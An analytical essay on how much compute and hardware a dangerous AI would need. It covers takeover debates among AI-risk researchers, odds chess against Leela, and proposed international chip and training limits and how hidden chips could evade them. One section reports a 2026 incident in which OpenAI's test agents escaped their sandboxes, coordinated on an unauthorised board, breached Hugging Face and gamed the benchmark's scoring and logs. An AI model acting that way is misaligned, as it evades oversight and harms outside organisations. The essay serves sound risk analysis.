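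They also disagreed about how many attempts an AI would get. Suppose a defence stops 93% of attacks. An attacker who can try fifty times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.93⁵⁰) of getting through at least once, but one who is shut down after the first failure has only a 7% chance. Byrnes thinks computer security is so poor that even groups of skilled government hackers can't keep each other out. The commenter thinks a misaligned AI would face severe consequences if caught, so a defence that is useless against ordinary criminals could still work against it.

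Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't gain power the way Stalin did, without superhuman intelligence. The commenter replied that Stalin waited a long time, already held a powerful office and didn't have to create a civilisation from nothing, and that a successful AI takeover would probably look similar. Another participant thought people would make a takeover easy by giving AIs more and more control, because companies want profits and powerful people want more power. The same participant said that an engineered plague might kill huge numbers of people but wouldn't make any chips. An AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to wait until robots could do the work that people do now.

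### Skill against material in chess

Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to general audiences, has compared a fight between humanity and an AGI to a chess amateur playing a grandmaster. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), titotal, the physicist who wrote about the falling apple, tested how much extra material the amateur would need.

titotal has a chess rating of about 1100. The opponent was Stockfish 14, a program with an estimated rating of 3549, against which such a player should win about one normal game in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it was much harder to beat, and titotal needed about fifty games to win one.

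titotal's main strategy was to exchange pieces. By the usual count, a full set is worth 39 points, and a set without the queen is worth 30, so the human starts with 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the human has 27 points against 18, or 50% more, and the program has fewer pieces left to set traps with. titotal concluded that there is always some shortage of resources that intelligence can't overcome.

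But Stockfish plays as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't try to exploit a weak player's likely mistakes. Readers objected, correctly, that a program built for handicap games would do much better. Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, trained special versions to play with missing pieces. They also had to change how the program searches for moves. *Search-contempt* (2025) explains that more calculation improved these versions only up to a point, after which they began to play like programs made for equal games. In one test where the program played without its queen, a new search method raised its share of wins from 35% to 58% with about the same amount of calculation.

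The new versions beat some of the world's best players in fast games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14 to 2 to a version that started without a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 to one that started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the program gave up its queen for only a knight. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games against it, with three minutes per player plus a second per move, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The program ran on a single RTX 4090 and could play eight games at a time.

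People do much better against the chess program Leela, when it starts with a piece missing, if they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six in faster games against Leela without a knight. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* (January 2025) reports that Joel Benjamin beat Leela without a knight by 4.5 to 3.5, with an hour each plus 30 seconds a move. The program has improved since. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, even though it moved at blitz speed. All five winners played with at least 97% accuracy by the usual computer measure. Even so, Leela's results without a rook were about 600 rating points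 worse in slow games than in blitz.

titotal's general point survives, since Leela would surely lose with only a king and three pawns. But the estimate of how much material an amateur needs was far too low. By December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master just to break even in blitz against a Leela without its queen. That is more than 1,000 points above titotal's rating, though titotal's games weren't blitz. An AI that copes badly with few resources may therefore be a poor guide to one whose training prepared it for exactly that.

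Chess leaves out most of what would matter in a real conflict. Both players see the whole board, and pieces can't be persuaded to change sides. titotal points out that secrets, new technology and betrayal would help the more intelligent side. But the AI could be at a much greater disadvantage than a player missing a queen, facing every army in the world while still depending on people for electricity. Losing its data centre would also impair its thinking, whereas a chess program thinks as well as before after losing a rook. The Leela programs had also played more than a million handicap games online by December 2025, and no AI could practise a takeover that often.

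### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested some of its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AIs can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It intended each agent, a copy of a model working alone on a task, to stay in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. According to OpenAI, agents instead contacted each other, reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

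METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with Greenblatt. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 taking part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that within four hours agents had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

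Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked. Under either account, they were trying to get a better score, not to take over anything. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, so some details may be wrong.

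The reported harm was small compared with anything in Yudkowsky's or Byrnes's scenarios. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement before it knew whose AI was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's technical report also describes an outage that agents had caused in OpenAI's own systems in early July.

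The incident is poor evidence that an AI can do much with little compute. The agents ran in OpenAI's evaluation environment, so OpenAI supplied the computing power to run the agents' models. It had also paid to train them, including the unreleased research model that OpenAI says was mainly responsible. The chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud computing company, told Reuters that the "rogue agent" had also used sandboxes that a customer had left open to anyone on the internet (quoted in Willison 2026). Yudkowsky expects an AI to get more hardware in roughly this way, but running a few programs in somebody else's sandbox takes far less computing power than running a large model there.

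It is better evidence for his claim about channels. OpenAI tried to keep the agents apart and offline, but they found ways to reach each other and the internet. Christiano can also point to the incident, because relatively weak AIs caused visible trouble long before any AI could overpower humanity. But visible trouble helps only if people respond to it. OpenAI says that in May agents had already found an unexpected way to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The commenter who argued with Byrnes expected an AI to face severe consequences if caught, but these agents could keep trying for weeks because nobody acted on the early signs.

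By METR's count, about 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack. One agent, quoted in the full *Brief independent investigation*, noticed what another was doing to Hugging Face, called it malicious and refused to join. An AI that spread copies of itself around the world, as Byrnes imagines, would have a much harder time if some copies reported the others.

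## Whether weak and overwhelming superintelligence should be kept apart

If an AI needs a data centre to become dangerous, people can try to keep it away from data centres. Restricting access won't help against an AI that can outwit everyone on the hardware it already has. Researchers disagree about whether the word "superintelligence" should cover both kinds of AI.

### Two dangers with one name

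Arnold proposed the phrase "overwhelming superintelligence" because people were using "superintelligence" loosely, even for systems that are brilliant at some coding tasks but unreliable at much else. He didn't think anyone could defend the older meaning of such a catchy word, so he preferred a clumsy phrase that few people would want to borrow. The AI he fears most is far more capable than all of humanity, or could quickly become so. It could out-plan everyone, and it would push even small differences between its goals and people's to an extreme. He thinks that if anyone builds one without aligning it very precisely, everyone will probably die.

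Shlegeris agreed that the concept is useful, but objected that Arnold's only mention of AIs that could quickly become overwhelming was in a parenthesis. Shlegeris thinks there is some level of ability at which controlling an AI is basically hopeless. Below that level, there may be AIs that people can still control but that could build an AI nobody can control. He thinks they could very likely do this within months to years if they were given or could steal the necessary resources, but he doesn't think it is obvious that they could do it "with extremely limited resources".

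Arnold replied that both kinds of AI worry him, the controllable kind somewhat less, but eventually agreed that people should distinguish the two. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky cares less about the distinction because he is more confident than Shlegeris that a weak superintelligence could manage with limited resources. Consistent with this, Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that an AI that passed a threshold not very far above the human level would quite probably go on to strong superintelligence, unless people had made it accept correction. MIRI also expects systems with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI says in these statements how much compute this would take, so the statements don't show whether they expect such an AI to manage on a few chips or assume it would have a data centre.

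### The rival terms

Shlegeris also disliked the word "overwhelmingly" in front of "superintelligent", because whether an AI overwhelms people depends on their defences as well as on its intelligence. An AI that could take over a world full of insecure computers might fail in a better prepared one. Arnold thought this was an advantage of the word, because people can protect themselves either by not building very powerful AIs or by making civilisation more robust. But he then explained that he meant an AI so intelligent that humanity would need drastic changes to keep up with it, such as increasing human intelligence or having trustworthy AIs watch over the whole planet's security.

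The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "quality superintelligence" for a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The term describes only the mind, so it applies equally to a mind on an isolated computer and a mind in charge of an army.

Another participant suggested the term "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger directly and doesn't assume that an AI must belong to a different class of intelligence to take over. Individual people have gained control of large parts of the world while being smarter than those around them in only a few ways. But nobody can say whether an AI is capable of a takeover without also describing its hardware, its human helpers and the defences it would face.

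"Independence-gaining" AI is an AI that could obtain energy, parts and everything else it needs without further human help. The person who proposed this term points out that how intelligent the AI must be depends on where it starts. With today's internet, it might earn money through intellectual work and order circuit boards by post. With the technology of the 1800s, it might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer. A computer that already ran a factory could be much less intelligent and still become independent.

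Byrnes's thought experiment about an AI with one chip, a solar panel and two robots shows how much these terms differ. That AI is only as capable as von Neumann, so it isn't a weak superintelligence. If Byrnes is right about the robots, the AI can gain independence. But it couldn't take over from living humans, since the example works only because everyone is already dead. A single scale of intelligence can't capture these differences, and people who argue about "superintelligence" without mentioning resources may have different situations in mind.

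### How much time the distinction buys

The value of separating weak from overwhelming superintelligence depends mainly on what it takes to get from one to the other.

| What a weak superintelligence needs to build an overwhelming one | Likely length of the weak stage | Effect of denying it chips | Value of the distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few chips and little data | Days or weeks | Small, because it probably has enough already | Low |
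| Large data centres and many experiments | Months or years | Large, because it can't go on without them | High |

The reasoning in the first row leaves out training time, which can be long when there are few chips. By Byrnes's low estimate of training compute, a single RTX 4090 would need almost eight years to train a human-level AI. Even if an overwhelming superintelligence took no more compute than that, people would still have years to notice an AI confined to that one card. The weak stage is short only if the AI needs little compute relative to the hardware it has.

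A misaligned AI might also hesitate to build a successor. If it can't solve the alignment problem, it can't be sure that the successor will share its goals, and a smarter AI with different goals would be a threat to it too. It might still take the risk if it expected people to shut it down soon.

Even a short delay can be useful if people know they are in it. A few weeks is long enough to switch off a server, but not to negotiate a treaty or do much alignment research. A longer delay may not help much more. In the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, one participant asked whether three years with nearly human-level AIs would change the conclusion that people shouldn't build superintelligence, but was pessimistic about making scientific breakthroughs in time. A critic of MIRI answered a similar point by saying that people could have human-level AIs do research, observe when serious misalignment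 appears, and give them tasks that would be too risky to trust to a superintelligence. This is a good reason to want the extra time, but companies might not use it that way.

The second row of the table holds only if people can deny a weak superintelligence the resources it needs. It could steal them, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident did use other people's computers, though nothing close to a data centre. But developers may well provide the resources themselves. A company that wants an AI to speed up its research has to let it run experiments, which would use the same chips that could train a successor. The company would then have to check what each experiment was for, which is much harder than refusing access.

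Arnold also worries about companies running large numbers of moderately superintelligent AIs, none threatening alone, that together gradually steer events to gain more power while remaining very useful. He compared this to modern humans sharing the planet with Neanderthals. Another participant pointed out that there is no good evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent, and Arnold gave up the original version of the example. But he noted that modern humans may have been better at acquiring and sharing innovations. If so, the example still suggests that a group can lose to another whose members are no smarter.

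It is also unclear what counts as one AI. A participant in the same discussion argued that copies that coordinate well should count as one system, and that a cautious estimate of the risk should compare all machine intelligence with the part of human intelligence that people can coordinate. By that standard, the compute needed to run a mind affects whether a weak superintelligence stays weak. The million copies that a large cluster could run under Byrnes's estimate might amount to an overwhelming superintelligence if they all worked together, which is much less likely for the 330 or so it could run under the Metaculus estimate.

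A shortage of resources may hold back one system without holding back the next. When a commenter suggested that the first self-improving AI might stop at a mildly superhuman level, another asked why a later system wouldn't go further within months or years. The reply was that shortages of compute, robotics or data would limit every system, and that progress would depend on how fast people supplied more. This limit is real, but it protects people only while nobody is adding chips, and AI companies add them constantly.

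A long period of weak superintelligence might also change how AIs behave. One critic of sudden takeover scenarios argues that AIs have good reason to compromise and cooperate with people and other AIs as long as they can't win a conflict. But an AI that expects to grow stronger would also have reason to stop cooperating once it no longer has to.

### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

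A long weak stage makes people safer only if they can use it to prepare for stronger AIs. Yudkowsky doubts that they can. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that someone will have to carry out a "pivotal act", a large action that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, though he doesn't think anyone should use a powerful AI that way.

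Yudkowsky says that nobody has managed to name a weak pivotal act, and he sees no reason why one should exist. It would have to be something that an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous, and that people cannot already do without AI. It would also have to stop any other AI from destroying the world a year later.

One critic replied that *AGI Ruin* tacitly assumes a sharp break between AIs too weak to help and AIs strong enough to kill everyone, with nothing useful in between. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that his argument doesn't need a sharp break. Suppose an AI's ability rises smoothly from 0 to 100, and that it becomes able to take over at 60 but able to protect the world only at 80. Slower progress would then lengthen the dangerous period before AI could protect the world. The critic therefore has to show that AIs become useful before they become dangerous, and the defender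 suggested naming examples.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on gradual progress alone, but it assumes that protection has to come from one act. Christiano rejects that assumption in the fifth disagreement of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he writes that no particular act needs to be pivotal to reduce the danger greatly. Aligned AIs could use up the "free energy" that a misaligned AI might exploit, advance alignment research, and demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI would be. He thinks searching for a single decisive act leads to unrealistic plans for AI companies.

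Christiano also thinks that aiming for the power a pivotal act requires would be dangerous. A company strong enough to take powerful computers away from everyone else could also dictate a new world order, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Changing policy by ordinary political means would be an unusual success, but he thinks it is much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is.

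Christiano's seventh disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how useful AIs will be before they are catastrophically dangerous. He expects them to start suggesting ideas, finding problems with those ideas and proposing changes, in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. In his nineteenth disagreement, he adds that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field, so people could use ideas from AIs they don't fully trust. Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't check an AI's proposals well enough when so much is at stake. Alignment may indeed be harder to check than most subjects, because a method that works on a weak AI might fail on an overwhelming one, and nobody can safely test it on an overwhelming one.

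Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he objects when Yudkowsky treats this as if people could learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He values weak AIs partly because they can fail without killing everyone. But he warns that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to learn from these failures.

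Suppose, as a made-up example, that twenty developers each have a 5% chance per year of losing control of an AI that then takes over. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 64%. If better alignment methods reduce each developer's chance to 1%, the total falls to 18%. But if one careless developer ignores the methods and has a 50% chance, the total rises to 59%. Christiano is right that many modest improvements can reduce the risk a great deal, but Yudkowsky is right that somebody still has to deal with the least careful developer. That might take laws and inspections rather than a pivotal act such as using an AI to burn GPUs.

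The value of the weak stage also depends on whether AIs speed up alignment research as much as capability research. Suppose that human researchers would take three years to get from weak to overwhelming superintelligence. If AIs make both kinds of research three times as fast, the stage lasts one year, and alignment researchers still complete three years' worth of work. If capability research is three times as fast but alignment research is only one and a half times as fast, alignment researchers complete only a year and a half's worth. Christiano's argument that both will accelerate together is therefore a reason to expect no less alignment work before the danger arrives, but not a reason to expect more.

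### Limits on chips and training runs

If building a dangerous AI takes a lot of compute, governments could prevent it by limiting compute. MIRI's researchers have written one of the strictest proposals for doing this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

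The ban would cover models that companies had already trained by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute produces dangerous abilities, and because models trained at the limit will become more capable as methods improve.

Other proposals allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits. The four are MIRI's, a "pause button" proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts limits on processing speed into H100s, counting each as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

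| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limits on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

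A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP assumes that the most dangerous AIs will come from enormous training runs. MIRI's ban applies to runs a thousand times smaller. A fixed limit becomes less strict as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of three a year, a run at MIRI's limit will produce in about six years what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP produces today. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes an earlier treaty draft by Miotti and Wasil that addresses this by requiring member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Researchers also disagree about whether a limit should count only the main training run or also the compute developers later use to improve and run the model.

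Yudkowsky's own institute relies heavily on counting chips, but Scher and colleagues don't claim that a superintelligence will always need a lot of them. They write that monitoring is practical because companies need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to build advanced AI with today's methods. They think the agreement would probably be enough if countries adopted it soon, but warn that this could change if better methods replaced hardware.

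They also want to stop development before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. MIRI's agreement would let anyone keep 16 chips without monitoring. At full speed, those chips could run 160 human-level minds under Byrnes's estimate of running compute, 16 if each mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or one mind at about 5% of human speed under the Metaculus estimate. The agreement is meant to prevent the stage of weak superintelligence from starting, so it doesn't depend on that stage being long.

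### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of such limits into tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones. They expect tracking and monitoring to remain workable as the compute needed for a dangerous AI falls. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use. In the worst case, governments could halt production or cut the power to a monitored facility.

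Hidden chips are much harder to find in smaller facilities. A centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. A centre with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public information. But a much larger centre could also escape notice if it were deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

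MIRI's limit of 16 chips is therefore about 600 times smaller than the smallest facility that satellites reliably find. At full speed, a centre with 10,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in about three weeks, and the hundred chips in the container would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four months. To find a facility as small as the container, governments would have to rely on sales records, informers, inspections and spies. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could leave only about a million unaccounted for, but that is still far more than anyone would need to violate the agreement.

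The limits could still help. If an overwhelming superintelligence takes 100,000 chips, the project would be difficult to hide, and even an imperfect agreement could delay it for a long time. If it takes only 100, governments would have to find almost every chip that somebody wanted to hide. Christiano also considers it a hard policy problem to persuade everyone not to build powerful AI, because countries have often failed to cooperate in this way even when the stakes were clear.

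### Restricting research

Because better methods reduce the need for chips, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. They describe three ways in which continued research could defeat their agreement:

- **Steady progress.** If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take less than 10²² in a little over four years. It would then need no permission at all, and home computers would eventually become dangerous.
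- **Sudden improvements.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress. Another improvement like that could weaken the agreement with little warning.
- **A different kind of AI.** They expect other approaches to AI to need far less compute than today's, and concede that their agreement wouldn't withstand the success of one.

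Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

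The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* considers how strict a limit on computers alone would have to be if a dangerous AI needed very little compute. It calls a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, almost certainly safe by itself, because an ordinary person's vocabulary wouldn't fit in its memory. It calls IBM's Watson, a 2011 computer about as fast as one RTX 4090, probably dangerous. Because people can connect many small computers into a large one, the legal limit for each would have to be at least a thousand times below the dangerous level. The post concludes that desktop computers might have to be much slower than a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card.

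Part of the case for putting the danger at Watson's level rests on a miscalculation. The author calculates that a computer as fast as Watson could have trained LaMDA, a Google language model, in less than a year. It would have taken more than a century, because Google used 1,024 chips and the calculation uses the speed of only one. The argument about connecting computers is still sound, and it applies to any limit on individual machines.

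Byrnes doubts that monitoring data centres would help much, because he expects AI that takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. MIRI's agreement would require approval for a training run of that size, but the 16 chips it leaves unmonitored could complete the run in about two weeks. The limits on chips would therefore do little against such AI, and the agreement would depend on its restrictions on research.

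Scher and colleagues would extend those restrictions to other kinds of AI if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but Byrnes expects the new kind to seem irrelevant until it is nearly finished. He estimates that ten people could then finish it in three years or less, so governments would have to recognise the danger in a small project that does nothing impressive. If Greenblatt is right that people will first need large clusters to make the new method work, limits on chips could stop them before the method became efficient enough to need only 16 chips.

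## What evidence could settle the disagreement

Governments may have to choose between restricting chips and restricting research before anyone knows whether Byrnes or Greenblatt is right. Building an overwhelming superintelligence would be the most direct way to find out how little compute one needs, but if Yudkowsky is right, it would kill the people who built it before they could publish the result.

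### Why the dispute is hard to test

Evidence that doesn't require building a dangerous AI is ambiguous. If ten more years pass and nobody builds a dangerous AI on a few chips, Christiano's view will look better, but there could still be an undiscovered method that needs little compute and data. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that there probably won't be a strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a serious risk every year, and that there may be no "fire alarm".

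Yudkowsky's predictions are especially hard to check. In his twenty-third disagreement, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky identifies considerations that matter in the long run and then asserts, without evidence, that they will matter soon. His example is the idea that AIs will cooperate by reading each other's code, which Christiano thinks will be far too messy for that at first. Such predictions apply only from some later point, so nothing that happens before then counts against them. Christiano says this makes Yudkowsky's record impossible to assess.

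Predictions that apply only late in AI development can still be right, but someone who makes only such predictions can't claim that the past twenty years have confirmed his way of thinking. Christiano suspects that Yudkowsky would like to make that claim. Christiano offered to make forecasts on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would distinguish their views.

Yudkowsky replies that the future is hard to predict. When he and Christiano looked for something to bet on in November 2021, he expected it to be very hard to find any event within five years that he thought was 75% likely and Christiano thought was 25% likely. The comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's post about the one bet they did agree on, show another problem. Yudkowsky had named several developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a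 four-year period before the world ends. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could have collected his winnings only when the world was too close to ending for several more years of growth.

Christiano also assumed that his probability for training runs costing $1 billion was much higher than Yudkowsky's. A bet on that would have been more relevant to the question of resources than the bet they made.

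### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more. Christiano first put it at 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking through ten past exams. He put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem in the contest at 4%.

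By Bayes's rule, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should favour Yudkowsky by two to one (16 ÷ 8) after a gold medal, or Christiano by about 1.1 to one (92 ÷ 84) after four years without one. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way.

Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six IMO problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. A comment on Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed the result.

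Christiano had warned that a gold medal would depend heavily on how hard the exam happened to be, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) suggests he was right. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated five of the 2025 problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. AI systems had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024 and one rated 30 in May 2025. Both companies' models failed on the sixth problem, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct that year, although he lost the wager. Epoch AI concludes that the medals were evidence of better reliability more than of new abilities.

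Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought he would learn little from it about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving.

The wager didn't mention compute. The models that won gold came from two companies with enormous resources, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's claim that it used only general-purpose techniques. A year earlier, as Willison notes, Google had needed custom systems and up to three days for some problems. Yudkowsky forecast the timing better, but the way the result came about looks more like the large industry that Christiano expects.

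One wager can't settle much. In another discussion, Christiano put 10 to 20% on the kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. Moving from 15% to 90% would take evidence that multiplies the odds by 51, which means nearly six independent results as informative as this wager's, all favoring Yudkowsky's view.

### A small group or a large industry

Yudkowsky's older forecasts have more to do with resources. In his twelfth disagreement, Christiano cites Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry, and uses it to question Yudkowsky's understanding of how research works. He doesn't say the forecast has failed, and strictly speaking it can't fail until somebody builds the kind of AI Yudkowsky meant.

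The trend in team size counts against the forecast. One critic estimated that far fewer than ten people worked on GPT-2, while OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 has about 290 names. A defender of the forecast answered that ten-person teams often outdo thousand-person ones in software, and that OpenAI started small when its competitors already had hundreds of employees. The defender later became less confident, but still expected many small groups to stay within a year of the leaders.

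Clear evidence about whether a small group can build a dangerous AI would not settle how much compute the AI needs. Ten people could prove Yudkowsky right about small groups but use a rented data centre to do it. It could also take a thousand people to find a method that runs on one graphics card.

### How each side reads the rise of language models

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013 with what had happened about ten years later. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to build AI from a large database of handwritten facts. He also looks right that AI would come before digital copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI projects would easily adopt each other's improvements. He also put more weight on hardware than Yudkowsky did.

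Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than compute, although he didn't rule out that some large agency would develop AI on huge amounts of hardware. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months, and better results nearly always depended on that growth. Those years would have surprised someone relying on Yudkowsky's forecasts more than someone relying on Hanson's.

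Their disagreement about whether an AI needs human knowledge is harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's view that a good design can do without it, but DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II* needed records of human games to get started, and language models learn from vast amounts of human writing.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that AI's heavy use of compute is "very much due to cognitive limitations of the researchers" and not a basic fact about computer science. He added that such limitations are often stable, so he wouldn't be surprised if AI kept using a lot of compute in the near future. Christiano draws the opposite lesson from the same years, arguing that giant projects increasingly produce the important results and that nine people taking over the world with AI looks even less likely than it did in 2008.

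This record doesn't refute Yudkowsky, but his explanation is testable. If AI needs so much compute because human researchers aren't clever enough, the need should fall steeply once much better researchers, including AIs, take over the work.

Many of the results that people cite in this debate, such as Olympiad medals, test scores and the length of the tasks that AIs can complete, show only how soon abilities arrive. They are evidence about resources only if developers also report the compute and data they used. If a model improves sharply after its developers spend ten times as much on training, that is no evidence that an AI could improve as much with a few chips.

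### Efficiency gains in small training runs

A yearly contest could measure how much better small training runs are getting. Entrants would train a model with 10¹⁸ FLOP, a little over three hours on an RTX 4090 at full speed, and judges would test it on new questions. The rules would have to forbid distillation from larger models. The judges would then work out how much compute an older method needs to do equally well.

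Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every 13 months for runs of this size. If that continues, efficiency will rise about 25-fold in five years. Christiano and Greenblatt should expect roughly that gain, with larger gains on large clusters. Yudkowsky and Byrnes should expect that a far larger gain is possible, but they need not expect anyone to find it within five years.

If no large gain appeared, Yudkowsky's defenders could say that researchers with big clusters have little reason to look for methods that help in small runs. This would be less convincing if the contest offered a lot of money and capable AIs did much of the searching. If a 10,000-fold gain did appear, Christiano's defenders could reply that it helps only with the simple things such small models can do, or that finding it took thousands of large experiments. They would have no good reply if the gain also worked in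 larger models and its discoverers had used only small machines.

### Matching the best models on a small budget

A small developer might also match the best existing models. Such a result would be easy to misjudge, because the final training run may need little compute only thanks to many earlier runs or a larger model's output. An auditor would have to count all the compute involved and test the model on tasks it couldn't have been trained on.

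The auditor could then compare the result with the usual rate of progress. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of ten a year, a model that matches the current best with a thousandth of the compute is three years ahead of the trend. If it falls by a factor of three, the model is more than six years ahead. Byrnes should expect the new kind of AI to open a gap of this size suddenly. Greenblatt should expect somebody with a large cluster to have used a less efficient version first.

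After such a surprise, Greenblatt could still say that matching existing models isn't superintelligence. Large companies might copy the method and develop it further, in which case large clusters would still reach dangerous levels first. That reply would fail if the small developer's AI immediately surpassed every other system at AI research on roughly a hundred gaming cards, but this evidence might come too late to be useful.

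However many years pass without a surprise, Byrnes can say that nobody has found the method yet. He would have much more trouble explaining a brain-like method that works, is public, and still needs large clusters for several years while it gradually automates research.

### Learning from less data

To measure sample efficiency, researchers could train models on as many words as a 13-year-old has heard or read, and compare their command of language with the child's. They would also have to report how much compute they used, because a jump in sample efficiency that required far more compute would not support Yudkowsky's claim that a dangerous AI could need little compute and data.

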